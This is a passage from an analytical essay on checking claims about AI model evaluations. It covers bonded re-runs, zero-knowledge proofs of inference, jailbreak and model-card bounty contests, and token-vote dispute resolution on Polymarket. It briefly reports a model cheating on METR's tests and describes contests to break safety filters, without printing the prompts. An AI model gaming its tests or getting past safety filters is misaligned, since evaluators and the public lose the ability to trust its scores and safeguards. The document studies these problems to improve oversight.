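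With *C* for the cost of the work, *R* for the fee, *S* for the bond and *r* for the share of all servers that the cheat controls, honesty is the only equilibrium if

*p* > *C*/((1 − *r*)(*R* + *S*)).

Suppose an answer costs 1 cent to compute and pays 1.5 cents, the bond is $10, and a cheater controls a tenth of the servers. The protocol then needs to check just over 0.11% of answers, or about one in 900. The $20,000 evaluation in the previous section needed a rate of about 8%, because its bond was only 12.5 times the cost of the work. Here the bond is 1,000 times the cost, so the scheme works well for individual answers that are cheap to compute.

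Gensyn's dispute protocol, Verde, gives every job to at least two providers and doesn't need a majority of them to be honest. If their results differ, a referee compares hashes of their intermediate results to find the first step where they disagreed, and then the first operation within that step. Both providers had the same inputs to that operation, so the referee can repeat just that operation to see who got it wrong. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The referee could be the customer or perhaps a program on a blockchain, although the best-known blockchain platform doesn't natively support this kind of arithmetic.

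Verde finds the right answer if at least one provider is honest. If both providers collude, no dispute arises and the false result stands. The paper leaves payments to providers and penalties for cheating to future work.

Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* describes ways to avoid running everything twice. A language model generates one token at a time, but a verifier who already has the full answer can check all its tokens in a single pass. For training, the verifier can rerun one randomly chosen part of the run, as long as the penalty for cheating is far larger than the pay for the job.

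Gensyn's Judge applies this to evaluation. An AI model grades other models' answers, and independent providers can re-run the grading. Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* says most such graders rely on closed services like GPT-5, which their owners may update without notice and outsiders can't reproduce. Judge was first used in a game where AI models bet on the answer to a reasoning problem as evidence appeared step by step. Early correct bets paid more, and Judge's grading determined the winning answer.

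Re-running the grading protects bettors from an operator who tampers with the verdict, but not from a bad grader, which would make the same mistake on every machine. Gensyn acknowledges that Verde shows only that the declared model produced the output.

### Proof instead of a bond

A provider can also attach a cryptographic proof to an answer. Anyone can check the proof without repeating the computation, and producing one for a false result is practically impossible. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the model's weights secret. Neither kind of proof requires a bond, a committee or an honest majority.

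The objection to proofs has been the amount of computation they require. In early 2025, Arun and colleagues put it at 10,000 times the original computation or more. The latest systems have far less overhead. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system from the company MoonMath.ai that takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation it proves. It also describes FlashProve, a competing system from Anthropic. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what a fast server needs to read the same text. The times below for zkLLM, an older system, come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

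| System | Model | Speed of proving | Size of proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one inference | 183 kB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, on one GPU | 135 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion | about 111 tokens per second, on one GPU | 18.8 MB | Yes |

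Solberg estimates that a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. A benchmark of 2,000 questions of that length would therefore cost about $128 to prove and take one GPU a little over two days. For an open model of moderate size, this is cheaper than almost any arrangement involving bonds and adjudicators. This comparison does not extend to tests in which a model works for hours. The longest text Sable has proved is 16,384 tokens, and the computation for attention, which relates each token to the earlier ones, grows with the square of the length.

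Both new systems produce proofs for a modified model that uses only whole numbers, which avoids the rounding problem. Sable's modified Qwen2.5 picks the same next token as the original only 86.3% of the time. Modified versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard benchmarks, so the changes may not affect a score much. But the proof covers only the modified model, so a provider would have to serve that version for the proof to apply to what customers get.

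According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof checks a single token by default, and an optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. A reply that the provider cut short would pass as a complete one. Sable checks the whole reply, including where it stops.

Faster methods prove only a sample of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes one that takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for zkLLM. A sampled check can miss cheating, so a penalty becomes useful again.

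### What a perfect re-run leaves open

All the re-running schemes above require verifiers to have the model. Zhang and Wang explicitly require every participant to have full access to it, and Gensyn's current tool for reproducible runs supports just over 40 open models. Outsiders have neither the weights of closed models like GPT-6 Astra nor the hidden instructions that the developer adds to each prompt, so they can't re-run a result, however large the bond.

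Zero-knowledge proofs could avoid this problem. A developer would publish a commitment to its weights, a cryptographic fingerprint that doesn't reveal them, and then prove that each answer came from those weights. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype, according to the research organisation FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026*. FlashProve appears to be that prototype, although its published measurements are on an open model from Meta. Song's system is meant for closed models running exactly as they do in production. So far, it has produced complete proofs only for small models, and at its default settings it would accept an answer even if almost half of the computation were wrong. Another option is to use secure chips that sign a statement about the software they ran, but Song objects that customers would then have to trust the chip maker.

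Even with a proof, the model tested may differ from the one customers use. Song lists ways a provider could save money without customers noticing: routing requests to a smaller model, compressing the weights, skipping layers, shortening the context, cutting reasoning time or returning an old answer to a similar question. A developer could do any of these for customers and still give the evaluator the full model, and a re-run of the evaluator's session would match perfectly. To rule this out, the developer would have to commit to the weights before the test, and customers would need proofs that their answers came from the same weights.

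An evaluator can also cheat in ways that re-running the test would not reveal. EigenAI lets the customer choose the seed, and the customer here would be the evaluator. The evaluator could run a benchmark with 20 different seeds and publish only the best result, and any verifier who re-ran it with that seed would get exactly the same output. If scores vary from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 20 runs will on average be about 1.9 points too high. To prevent this, someone else would have to choose the seed, or it would have to come from a public source of randomness after the evaluator had registered the test.

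Re-running a test also doesn't correct for leaked questions. A model trained on the answers will give them again on any machine, and a cryptographic proof would certify the inflated score. Re-running can't show whether the test measures what the claim is about, either. Ortega, Decker and Boneville concede in *Introducing REE* that a receipt from Gensyn's tool can't show whether a benchmark was well designed. An exact re-run of METR's tests on GPT-5.6 Sol would have reproduced the model's cheating, and METR would still have had to decide how to count it.

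## Do bounties find false claims about AI models?

A bounty pays outsiders to look for evidence that a test missed, whereas re-running the test repeats any mistakes in its design. Outsiders can often do this without the model's weights. Since one good example proves that a flaw exists, bounties seem well suited to exposing false claims that a model is safe or reliable.

### A contest to prove the documentation wrong

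The closest trial of this idea was a two-day contest in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024, *To Err is AI*). They received the model card, a document that sets out what a model is for and how well it performs. A "flaw" was behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope, so to win a prize participants had to show that the documentation was wrong or incomplete.

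The 495 participants submitted 200 reports. A panel from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, judged whether each flaw was significant, was supported by the evidence and contradicted the model card. The panel paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. McGregor and colleagues don't say how many reports the panel accepted. If every award was either $50 or $500, apart from one $1,000 bonus, the panel made between 20 and 110 awards.

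The organisers had deliberately put claims in the model card that OLMo couldn't meet. The contest therefore shows that outsiders can find false claims when there are plenty of them, but not how likely they would be to find a single one in careful documentation.

The reports were hard to judge because each one made a small scientific argument. The panel began with quick checks and sent most reports back at that stage, usually because the hacker had produced a single example of a known type of failure. One working attack proves a vulnerability in ordinary software, but one harmful answer from a language model doesn't necessarily contradict the documentation, because the model's answers vary and the developer may admit that its filter sometimes fails. The hacker has to show that the model fails systematically, which takes many more examples.

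During the contest, the panel introduced $50 prizes for interesting single prompts and $500 prizes for evidence of systematic failure. Hackers then began mass-producing jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, to collect $50 for each. At the end of the first day, the panel stopped paying the smaller prize for jailbreaks. This change and the panel's early rejections frustrated one security engineer, but he kept going and won $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 awards.

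Some of the problems lay outside the model. A policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented, and the model card seemed to endorse this use. Another Allen Institute document ruled out such use, but the participants hadn't seen it, so the panel corrected the card. The panel also found that OLMo's safety filter, WildGuard, was more permissive than intended. When it detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, which didn't guarantee a refusal. Many of the successful jailbreaks may therefore have been due more to this set-up than to either model.

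McGregor and colleagues conclude that developers should describe the whole system, including its filters, and state clearly which uses they support. They also recommend that developers give hunters templates and examples of successful reports, and have experts ready to judge specialised ones. The contest software logged every prompt and answer, which would be particularly useful for checking evaluations because it kept hackers from hiding the cases where the model had behaved well. Even so, spot checks found several reports whose arguments didn't match their own data.

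### Prizes for breaking a safeguard

AI developers usually run narrower contests. They offer a prize for a "universal jailbreak", a single technique that gets a model to answer a range of dangerous questions.

Anthropic used this approach to test a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers, which filter out requests and answers related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. The top prize was $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got all ten answers, and nobody found one. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed by the requirement to answer all ten, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps.

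In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demo with eight questions to the public for a week. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 researchers took part in over 300,000 chats. Four teams earned a total of $55,000 for universal, near-universal or multiple jailbreaks. The two contests used different versions of the system and different questions, so these jailbreaks don't prove that the first group missed something. But they do show that such filters could be broken, even though 3,000 hours of attempts had failed months earlier.

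The newer programmes mostly offer more money but admit only approved applicants. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of unreleased filters. When the programme ended, Anthropic did not announce whether anyone had won. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed biological information. It gives hunters free access to a copy of the latest model with its filters in place.

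OpenAI's programmes also concentrate on biology. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to ten questions with one prompt and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts, which partly meets Willison's objection. In April 2026, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* reduced the number of questions to five and left smaller awards to OpenAI's discretion. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the top prize to $50,000 and made the programme permanent.

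OpenAI also has a public programme for other safety problems, such as text that an attacker plants to hijack somebody's AI agent. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) published in March, such an attack must work at least 50% of the time to qualify. Hunters therefore know in advance how much evidence they need, unlike in the OLMo contest. But an attack that works 40% of the time would not qualify, even though it could do a lot of damage. The programme does not cover ordinary jailbreaks.

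A safeguard can also survive a bounty and still become controversial. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it said that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak (Help Net Security, *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*). Three days later, the US government imposed export controls because Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for all users until 1 July. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor because weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities and no universal jailbreak was known.

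In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) claims that 11 known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Hall's organisation, 0DIN, runs a rival bounty programme, so it has an interest in such findings, just as Anthropic has an interest in playing them down. Both may be right, because a model can resist every universal jailbreak people have tried and still fail against some narrower ones.

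### Hunts for errors in benchmarks

Some false claims about models come from errors in the benchmark. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of about 2,500 very difficult academic questions, had a public bounty for errors after its release in January 2025. That summer, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers to the chemistry and biology questions without images. The organisers' own review of a similar group of questions found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. By either estimate, many doubtful answers remained after the bounty.

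Outsiders can't look for errors in questions they can't see, such as most of those in FrontierMath, a benchmark that Epoch AI had to correct in June 2026. Paying a few outside mathematicians to check secret problems under a confidentiality agreement would cost more than an open contest, but it would keep the questions out of training data. Benchmark developers could also offer public bounties on retired questions. This would come too late to correct the original scores, but it would give readers an idea of how many errors the remaining questions contain.

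### What an unclaimed prize shows

Suppose a reader has 100 safety claims that look equally plausible and thinks 30 of them are false. A sponsor offers a prize for refuting each one. If hunters find a real flaw 80% of the time, they expose 24 of the false claims. Of the 76 claims left, 6 are false, so a claim whose prize nobody has won has about an 8% chance of being false. If hunters find a real flaw only 10% of the time, they expose 3 false claims, and 27 of the remaining 97 are false. The probability then falls only from 30% to about 28%.

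This is an application of Bayes' rule. If the prior probability that a claim is false is *q*, and hunters would find a real flaw with probability *h*, then the probability that the claim is false after nobody has won the prize is

*q*(1 − *h*)/(1 − *qh*).

The formula assumes that judges always pay for a real flaw and never for a false one. The value of an unclaimed prize as evidence therefore depends mostly on *h*, which sponsors rarely try to estimate.

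More hunters help, up to a point. If each has an independent 1% chance of finding the flaw, 10 hunters find it about 10% of the time and 160 find it about 80% of the time. In practice, hunters read the same articles and try the same tricks, so the hundredth adds much less than the tenth. If hunters lack the model's weights and half of all flaws can't be found without them, *h* can't exceed 50% however many people join, and the 30% suspicion can't fall below about 18%.

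Participant counts can also overstate how closely a system was examined. In a study for the think tank Rethink Priorities, Patrick Levermore notes that fewer than 1% of the accounts on HackerOne, a platform for software bounties, have ever earned a cash prize. Many of the others may have barely looked for flaws. Anthropic's 183 participants each spent about 16 hours on the first contest, a real effort but far less than a professional security review of an important system might involve.

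The size of the prize affects how many skilled people take part and how long they keep trying. If one of Anthropic's participants had won the $15,000, the group would have earned at most about $5 an hour. Levermore reports that hunters on HackerOne care more about learning than about money, so a small prize can still attract people. But a specialist who charges $100 an hour, expects to need 100 hours and sees a 10% chance of success would need a prize of $100,000 to match her usual rate, which is twice OpenAI's current maximum. She will want even more if she thinks the claim is probably true. The claims that deserve the most trust therefore attract the least scrutiny, which is the verifier's dilemma again.

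A sponsor could measure *h* by planting flaws, much as TrueBit plants wrong answers. For example, the sponsor could secretly weaken ten copies of a safeguard in different ways and include them in the contest. If hunters broke eight of the ten, that would be some evidence that *h* is near 80% for similar flaws. This estimate would be much better than a guess, though ten is a small sample and natural flaws may be harder to find than planted ones.

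### Floods of worthless reports

Open contests also attract people who haven't found anything. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* describes how the small security team at curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, struggled with invalid reports, many of them machine-written. The team once received seven reports in sixteen hours, and none identified a vulnerability. The project ended its bounty at the end of January 2026.

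Daniel Stenberg, curl's maintainer, had tried several milder remedies. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports, according to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software. People he banned could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

Curl moved its security reports to GitHub, found this unsatisfactory and returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards, according to *curl security moves again* (2026). By April, reports had increased in both number and quality, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). daily.dev's summary of his post, also titled *High-Quality Chaos*, says that 15–16% of reports were again identifying real vulnerabilities, though nearly all reports showed signs of AI assistance.

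Stenberg, who posts as bagder, explained the improvement this way: "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". But the payments had stopped only weeks before the quality improved, so curl's experience doesn't show how much each change contributed. It does suggest that a ban on AI-assisted reports would now exclude most of the good ones.

A refundable deposit would attack the incentive directly. Suppose a report has a probability *v* of winning a reward *B*, and the hunter loses a deposit *D* if it fails. If writing the report costs nothing, submitting it is unprofitable when

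*D* > *vB*/(1 − *v*).

A $3 deposit is enough to deter someone from submitting a machine-written report with a 1 in 200 chance of winning $500. For a $35,000 prize, the deposit has to be about $176, which would hardly deter a hunter with an even chance of winning. Unlike a ban, a deposit also works against someone who keeps opening new accounts.

But honest reports often fail too. Even in a period that Stenberg considers good, about five in six reports to curl don't lead to a confirmed vulnerability. If curl kept a deposit from each of those people, it would punish many who had done careful work. The security engineer at DEF CON might also have left after his first rejections. A better rule would refund the deposit whenever the hunter submitted genuine logs and a test the judges could repeat, even if they decided the flaw was already known or too minor. Forfeited deposits should not go to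 the developer, which would otherwise profit from rejecting reports.

Deposits also wouldn't reduce the work of handling valid reports. Curl may publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, a record for the project. McGregor and colleagues suggest filtering reports by the hunter's track record, and most of the safeguard programmes vet applicants, which has a similar effect. Both methods save the judges time but shut out newcomers, which lowers *h* if the newcomers would have tried something different.

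### Judging, secrecy and dangerous findings

In most of these programmes, the developer decides whether somebody has refuted its own claim. Under its terms, Anthropic judges jailbreaks by its "sole criteria and discretion", using an internal grading rubric. Kovacs, of the news site SecurityWeek, reports that Anthropic rejected one outside claim about Fable 5 because it decided that some of the outputs had come from other models and that the rest contained only already public information. Anthropic may well have been correct, but readers had no independent verdict to consult.

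Publishing the criteria would be a first step. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic released a draft scale, developed with industry partners, that rates cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much capability a jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works for, and how easily attackers could learn about it and use it. Assessors may raise the calculated rating but not lower it.

This scale measures danger, but a bounty on a claim has to depend on whether the claim was false. A jailbreak scores 0 if it adds nothing to what attackers can already do with other tools. If the developer had claimed that its filter blocked that request, the jailbreak would still prove the claim wrong. To reassure outsiders, a developer could let an independent body set the criteria and make the decision.

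The secrecy terms are a bigger problem for using bounties as evidence. Participants in Anthropic's programme can't disclose a jailbreak without permission, even after the company has fixed it. OpenAI's biology programmes place all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. An outsider who hears nothing can't tell whether nobody won the prize or the developer paid quietly. If the developer would have stayed silent in either case, an outsider who thought there was a 30% chance that someone had won has no reason to change that estimate.

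A developer has good reasons to keep the techniques secret, at least until it has fixed the problem. But it could publish the number of hunters, the hours they spent, the exact criterion and the number of successful claims without helping attackers much. HackerOne's figures for the February 2025 challenge show that this is possible. For such figures to be useful, the developer would have to promise before the contest began that it would publish them, since it could otherwise announce only the prizes that nobody had won.

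The last problem is that succeeding in a biology contest means obtaining information that the developer considers dangerous. Developers try to limit the damage by vetting applicants, requiring secrecy and restricting the contest to a fixed list of questions. Levermore worries more about contests that reward people for eliciting dangerous abilities. To test whether a model can copy itself, an amateur might use the open internet instead of the sealed environment that professional testers might use.

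Alex Rice of HackerOne told Levermore that well-resourced criminals will probably find such weaknesses anyway, so bounties improve the chance that well-intentioned people find them first. This argument is strongest when the developer can fix the flaw quickly. It is weaker for AI models, where a fix may have to wait for the next version, and weakest for knowledge that would remain dangerous after any fix.

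### Levermore's case for and against

In a study written in the first half of 2023, Levermore concluded that AI safety bounties were worth a trial. He expected them to produce vivid examples of AI failures that would interest policymakers, and to identify talented testers whom companies could later hire. He also thought outsiders would be less likely than employees to test a model leniently. He expected only a few new insights into the models themselves.

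Levermore's main example, OpenAI's 2022 ChatGPT Feedback Contest, was not very encouraging. It drew 1,500 entries for 20 prizes of $500 in credits, or about $7 per entry. One researcher told Levermore that none of the entries had given OpenAI's researchers a valuable new insight, and blamed this mainly on how OpenAI had set up the contest. The researcher recommended asking each entrant for a collection of examples that pointed to one specific problem. The OLMo panel arrived at much the same rule a year after Levermore finished his study.

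Levermore also gave reasons to expect less from these programmes than from software bounties. Developers can't easily patch an AI model, so hunters don't see quick results and companies have less to gain. Much of the harm from a flaw falls on people outside the company, which also weakens its reason to pay. Secret contests might reduce public knowledge, because people would privately submit examples they would otherwise have posted online. He thought the risk of accidents might eventually outweigh the benefits as models become more capable, so he recommended reviewing the safety of public testing every year.

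He compared three designs and preferred the one in which an independent organisation defines dangerous capabilities and pays anyone who demonstrates one that earlier testing missed. Prizes would range from $1,000 to $1 million, and he estimated that a trial would take about $500,000 and four months of staff time. An open contest run by a developer and judged by a panel would cost about $50,000. Inviting about 20 vetted hunters to test a private system for a week would cost about $260,000.

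The programmes developers have set up since then look more like Levermore's cheaper options, with their own staff as judges and top prizes of at most $50,000. His preferred design has clear advantages for checking claims. Large prizes and precise criteria should attract more serious hunters, which raises *h*, and an independent organisation has less reason to hide a payout. One of his objections also matters less here, because a flaw that nobody can fix still refutes the claim that it doesn't exist. The obvious obstacle is funding. Levermore expected philanthropists or governments to provide it, although an evaluator who was confident in a claim could also put up part of the prize as a bond.

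## Who decides whether a disputed claim was false?

Someone has to decide whether a bond's owner should lose it. In most bounty programmes for AI models, the developer judges its own claims. Some blockchain projects instead hold a vote among the owners of a particular token. The largest such system is UMA, which settles disputed bets on Polymarket, a site where people trade contracts on elections, sport, wars and other events. Like an adjudicator of evaluation bonds, UMA's voters decide whether a published claim was false, knowing that other people's money depends on the answer, although the bets they judge are not AI evaluations.

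Polymarket's staff used to resolve disputes. According to The Wall Street Journal, the company began handing this job to UMA in early 2022, when it settled with a US regulator over alleged rule violations. Leaving the decision to scattered UMA token holders supported Polymarket's argument that it was an offshore platform outside US regulation, so the arrangement had legal advantages whether or not the votes were accurate.

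### From proposal to vote

A Polymarket contract normally goes through these steps:

1. Once the outcome seems clear, someone proposes an answer and deposits a bond, typically $750.
2. For a fixed period, between two hours and two days, anyone can challenge the answer by depositing an equal bond. If nobody does, the answer stands.
3. A first challenge usually restarts the process, and someone proposes an answer again.
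4. If someone challenges the new answer too, UMA's token holders vote. They debate the question on the chat platform Discord, submit secret votes and reveal them later. Votes count in proportion to the tokens that each voter has staked, and an answer needs 65% to win. This takes two to four days.
5. Voters in the minority lose some of their tokens to the majority.

Few contracts reach a dispute. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes against 159,447 proposals, or about 1%. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, found that more than half of the disputes concerned answers proposed too early. Restarting the process is an easy way to handle those.

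The $750 bond does little to deter a serious cheat. Under the condition derived earlier, a trader who stood to gain $100,000 from a false answer would propose it unless the chance of exposure was above 99%. Other traders protect Polymarket because they would lose money if the false answer stood, which gives them a reason to watch for it and challenge it. No comparable group would lose a known sum because of an inflated benchmark score.

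### Paying voters to agree

UMA has no independent record of correct answers to check votes against, so it rewards voters for agreeing with one another. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people can often coordinate without talking if each chooses what they expect the others to choose. Economists call such a choice a Schelling point. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, applied the idea to voting in a design he named SchellingCoin. As *Accord* (2026) describes it, a voter with *h* tokens gains δ*h* for voting with the majority and loses δ*h* for voting against it, where δ is a fraction set by the rules.

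If voters are asked who won a football match, each expects the others to look up the score and report the actual winner, so she does best by doing the same. The truth is the obvious answer for voters to agree on, and they don't have to trust each other.

However, the payment for a given vote depends only on how the others vote. A voter who thinks "Yes" will win with probability *q* expects to earn δ*h*(2*q* − 1) by voting "Yes" and to lose the same amount by voting "No". If she has $10,000 in tokens, δ is 1%, and she sees a 70% chance that "Yes" will win, she expects to gain $40 by voting "Yes" and to lose $40 by voting "No", even if she is sure that "No" is correct. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, compares this to Keynes's beauty contest, in which people try to pick the face that everyone else will pick.

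Anything that all voters can see may therefore replace the truth as the Schelling point. *SoK* warns that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth if large holders visibly back a wrong answer early. Secret ballots should help, but UMA's voters debate in public first. Some traders also look to UMA.rocks for guidance, a service that pools people's tokens and has cast 8% of the votes in recent disputes.

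A voter's own bets can also outweigh the penalty. Suppose, again with δ at 1%, that a voter holds $100,000 in tokens and owns contracts that pay $50,000 if the answer is "Yes". He believes that "No" is correct and will win unless his vote tips the result, and there is a 5% chance that it will. Voting "Yes" earns him $1,600 on average, compared with $1,000 for voting "No".

### The P + epsilon bribe

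Buterin also described a bribe that exploits the reward for agreement. *Analysing Attacks on Blockchain Systems in a Layer-based Approach* (2024) sets out a simple version in which each voter receives *P* for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. Suppose the true answer is "No". A briber promises to pay *P* plus a tiny amount, ε, to everyone who votes "Yes", but only if "No" wins.

| The voter's choice | Most others vote "No" | Most others vote "Yes" |
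|---|---|---|
| "No" (the truth) | *P* | 0 |
| "Yes", without the bribe | 0 | *P* |
| "Yes", with the bribe | *P* + ε | *P* |

With the bribe on offer, "Yes" pays more than "No" in both columns. A voter who cares only about money will vote "Yes" whatever she expects the others to do. If all the voters reason this way, "Yes" wins and the voting system pays each of them the usual *P*. The briber owes nothing, because he promised to pay only if "Yes" lost.

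He does need enough money to make the promise believable, and he has to pay if too few people accept. Under the SchellingCoin rule, someone who votes with the minority loses δ*h* and also misses a gain of δ*h*, so the bribe has to exceed 2δ*h*. Suppose the voters together hold $30 million in tokens and δ is 1%. If holders of 40% of the tokens take the bribe and "No" still wins, he owes them slightly more than $240,000. That could be a reasonable gamble for someone with several million dollars at stake. A higher penalty would make the bribe more expensive, but people who vote honestly against a mistaken majority would also lose more.

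*Analysing Attacks* calls this a theoretical attack. Voters may distrust the briber or worry that a scandal would make their tokens worthless, and someone with the opposite bet could offer a competing bribe. A more direct method is to buy tokens and vote.

### What it costs to control a vote

Liu and colleagues compared the cost of that method with the possible gain, which they estimated from a market's open interest, the total value of the bets still awaiting a result. An attacker needs 65% of the votes. If the open interest is $10 million, voters must have staked at least $15.4 million in total for a 65% share to be worth as much as the attacker's gain.

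The usable data cover 3,029 Polymarket markets that somebody challenged before June 2026. In 24 of these, the money at stake exceeded the value of the tokens needed to control the vote. That is only 0.8%, but an attacker can choose which markets to attack.

Open interest overstates an attacker's gain, because he doesn't own every contract that would pay out. He must buy contracts on the false answer, although these may cost only a few cents per dollar of payout once the truth is known. The value of the tokens also overstates his cost, because UMA's rules treat the winning answer as correct. A dishonest majority therefore keeps its tokens and collects the honest minority's penalties. If the attacker bought $10 million in tokens and their price then fell by 30%, he would lose about $3 million. *SoK* points out that the lower price would also make the next attack cheaper.

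He might not have to buy many tokens if a few existing holders cooperated. When *SoK* appeared in October 2025, five wallets (accounts on the blockchain) controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes, and 13 controlled more than 65%. One person can own several wallets, so even fewer people may have controlled those votes.

### Four disputed markets

The clearest mistake concerned a market with about $7 million in trading volume on whether Ukraine would agree to a US minerals deal before April 2025. Liu and colleagues report that no qualifying agreement existed when somebody proposed "Yes". Someone challenged the proposed answer, but the final answer was still "Yes". *SoK* cites the case as an example of voters following large holders. It is reasonable to suspect manipulation because the result contradicted public evidence, but a few confident and mistaken holders could have produced the same result if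 the others feared ending up in the minority.

Bad wording seems to explain more of the dispute over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025, a market with over $200 million in volume. Zelensky went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. The BBC and other outlets called this a suit, according to *When prediction markets fail* by a16z crypto, a venture capital firm that invests in the industry. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, report that some traders disagreed because he had no tie or matching set. Honest voters could also have disagreed about whether it was a suit. The voters chose "No", and losing traders accused UMA of manipulation, which its co-founder Hart Lambur denied.

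In June 2026, voters had to decide whether an event counts if it becomes public only after the deadline. The market was on whether Strategy, a company with large bitcoin holdings, would sell any bitcoin before 31 May. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) reports that some traders believed Strategy had sold in time, although the sale became public only in a later regulatory filing. The voters chose "No" despite these traders' objections.

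The largest dispute, later that month, was about a permanent peace deal between the United States and Iran. Traders had exchanged more than $345 million across contracts with various deadlines, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026). This figure is trading volume, which counts a contract each time it changes hands, so less money depended on the vote.

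The rules required the agreement to show that hostilities had ended or would permanently cease. The two governments' memorandum declared an "immediate and permanent end" to military operations, but it also committed them to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days, and President Trump said he might resume bombing if he didn't like it. The date was also disputed. Calcalist's *Was the Iran deal real?* explains that the contract for 15 June required a signing or clear confirmation by both governments, and that critics date the formal signing to 17 June. Supporters of "Yes" pointed out that Trump had already declared the deal complete and that Iran's security council had confirmed it.

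The voters chose "Yes". Ynet's *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket's Iran deal ruling* cites an analysis by a trader who lost about $2,300. He found that 565 people had voted and that the seven largest holders, who all voted "Yes", had 50.3% of the votes. He concluded that these seven had effectively decided the result. His group is threatening to sue.

This concentration is worrying, but it doesn't show that the seven overruled everybody else. The Block reported during the vote that over 99% of voting power had backed "Yes". If the final count was similar, about 98% of the remaining votes also went to "Yes". The smaller voters may have agreed with the large ones or copied them, and the totals don't show which.

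Manipulation and bad wording need different remedies. More honest voters might have changed the Ukraine result, but they could not have established whether a deal is permanent when its final terms are still open. Polymarket tries to prevent such disputes by publishing clarifications. Nechepurenko found 1,549 of them, most published after the market was created but before anyone had proposed an answer. A clarification can make a vote unnecessary, but it also lets the platform change the terms of bets people have already made.

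Careful drafting may not prevent most disputes. Wen and colleagues showed four language models the rules of 1,098 markets, half of which had led to disputes. The best model identified the disputed markets with 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that disputes arise mainly from unclear or changing events and only partly from the wording of the rules.

### Voters with money on the result

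Nothing prevents UMA's voters from betting on the markets they judge. A Wall Street Journal analysis of a year of votes, published in May 2026, linked at least 60% of active voters directly to Polymarket accounts. The Journal's publisher has a data partnership with Polymarket. At least one voter had bet on the result in more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five. The ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputes.

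James Fry, a spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA, replied that it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost money. Polymarket pointed out that only 0.2% of its contracts trigger a vote.

Neither side's numbers measure how often a vote went wrong. The Journal's figures count an interested voter as a conflict even if he had too few tokens to affect the result, but the analysis must have missed anyone who bet through an account that nobody could trace to them. The 0.2% is a share of contracts rather than of trading volume, and some of the most heavily traded contracts are disputed. According to Wen and colleagues, disputed markets had accounted for about $972 million in trading by October 2025. Polymarket also had more disputes in the first months of 2026 than in all of 2025.

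One voter, known as Scout, defended the practice to the Journal. He said that voters without a bet spend at most five minutes on research, and that the alternative to conflicted traders is "morons with no conflict of interest." UMA.rocks had dismissed him from its voting committee over allegations of earlier market manipulation, which he denied.

A larger stake can motivate more research. Someone who risks a $100 penalty won't spend a day reading documents, but a trader with $50,000 at stake might. He has a reason to vote correctly if he works out the answer before betting on it. But if he bet weeks earlier, he wants his research to support the answer he already bet on.

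### Other judges

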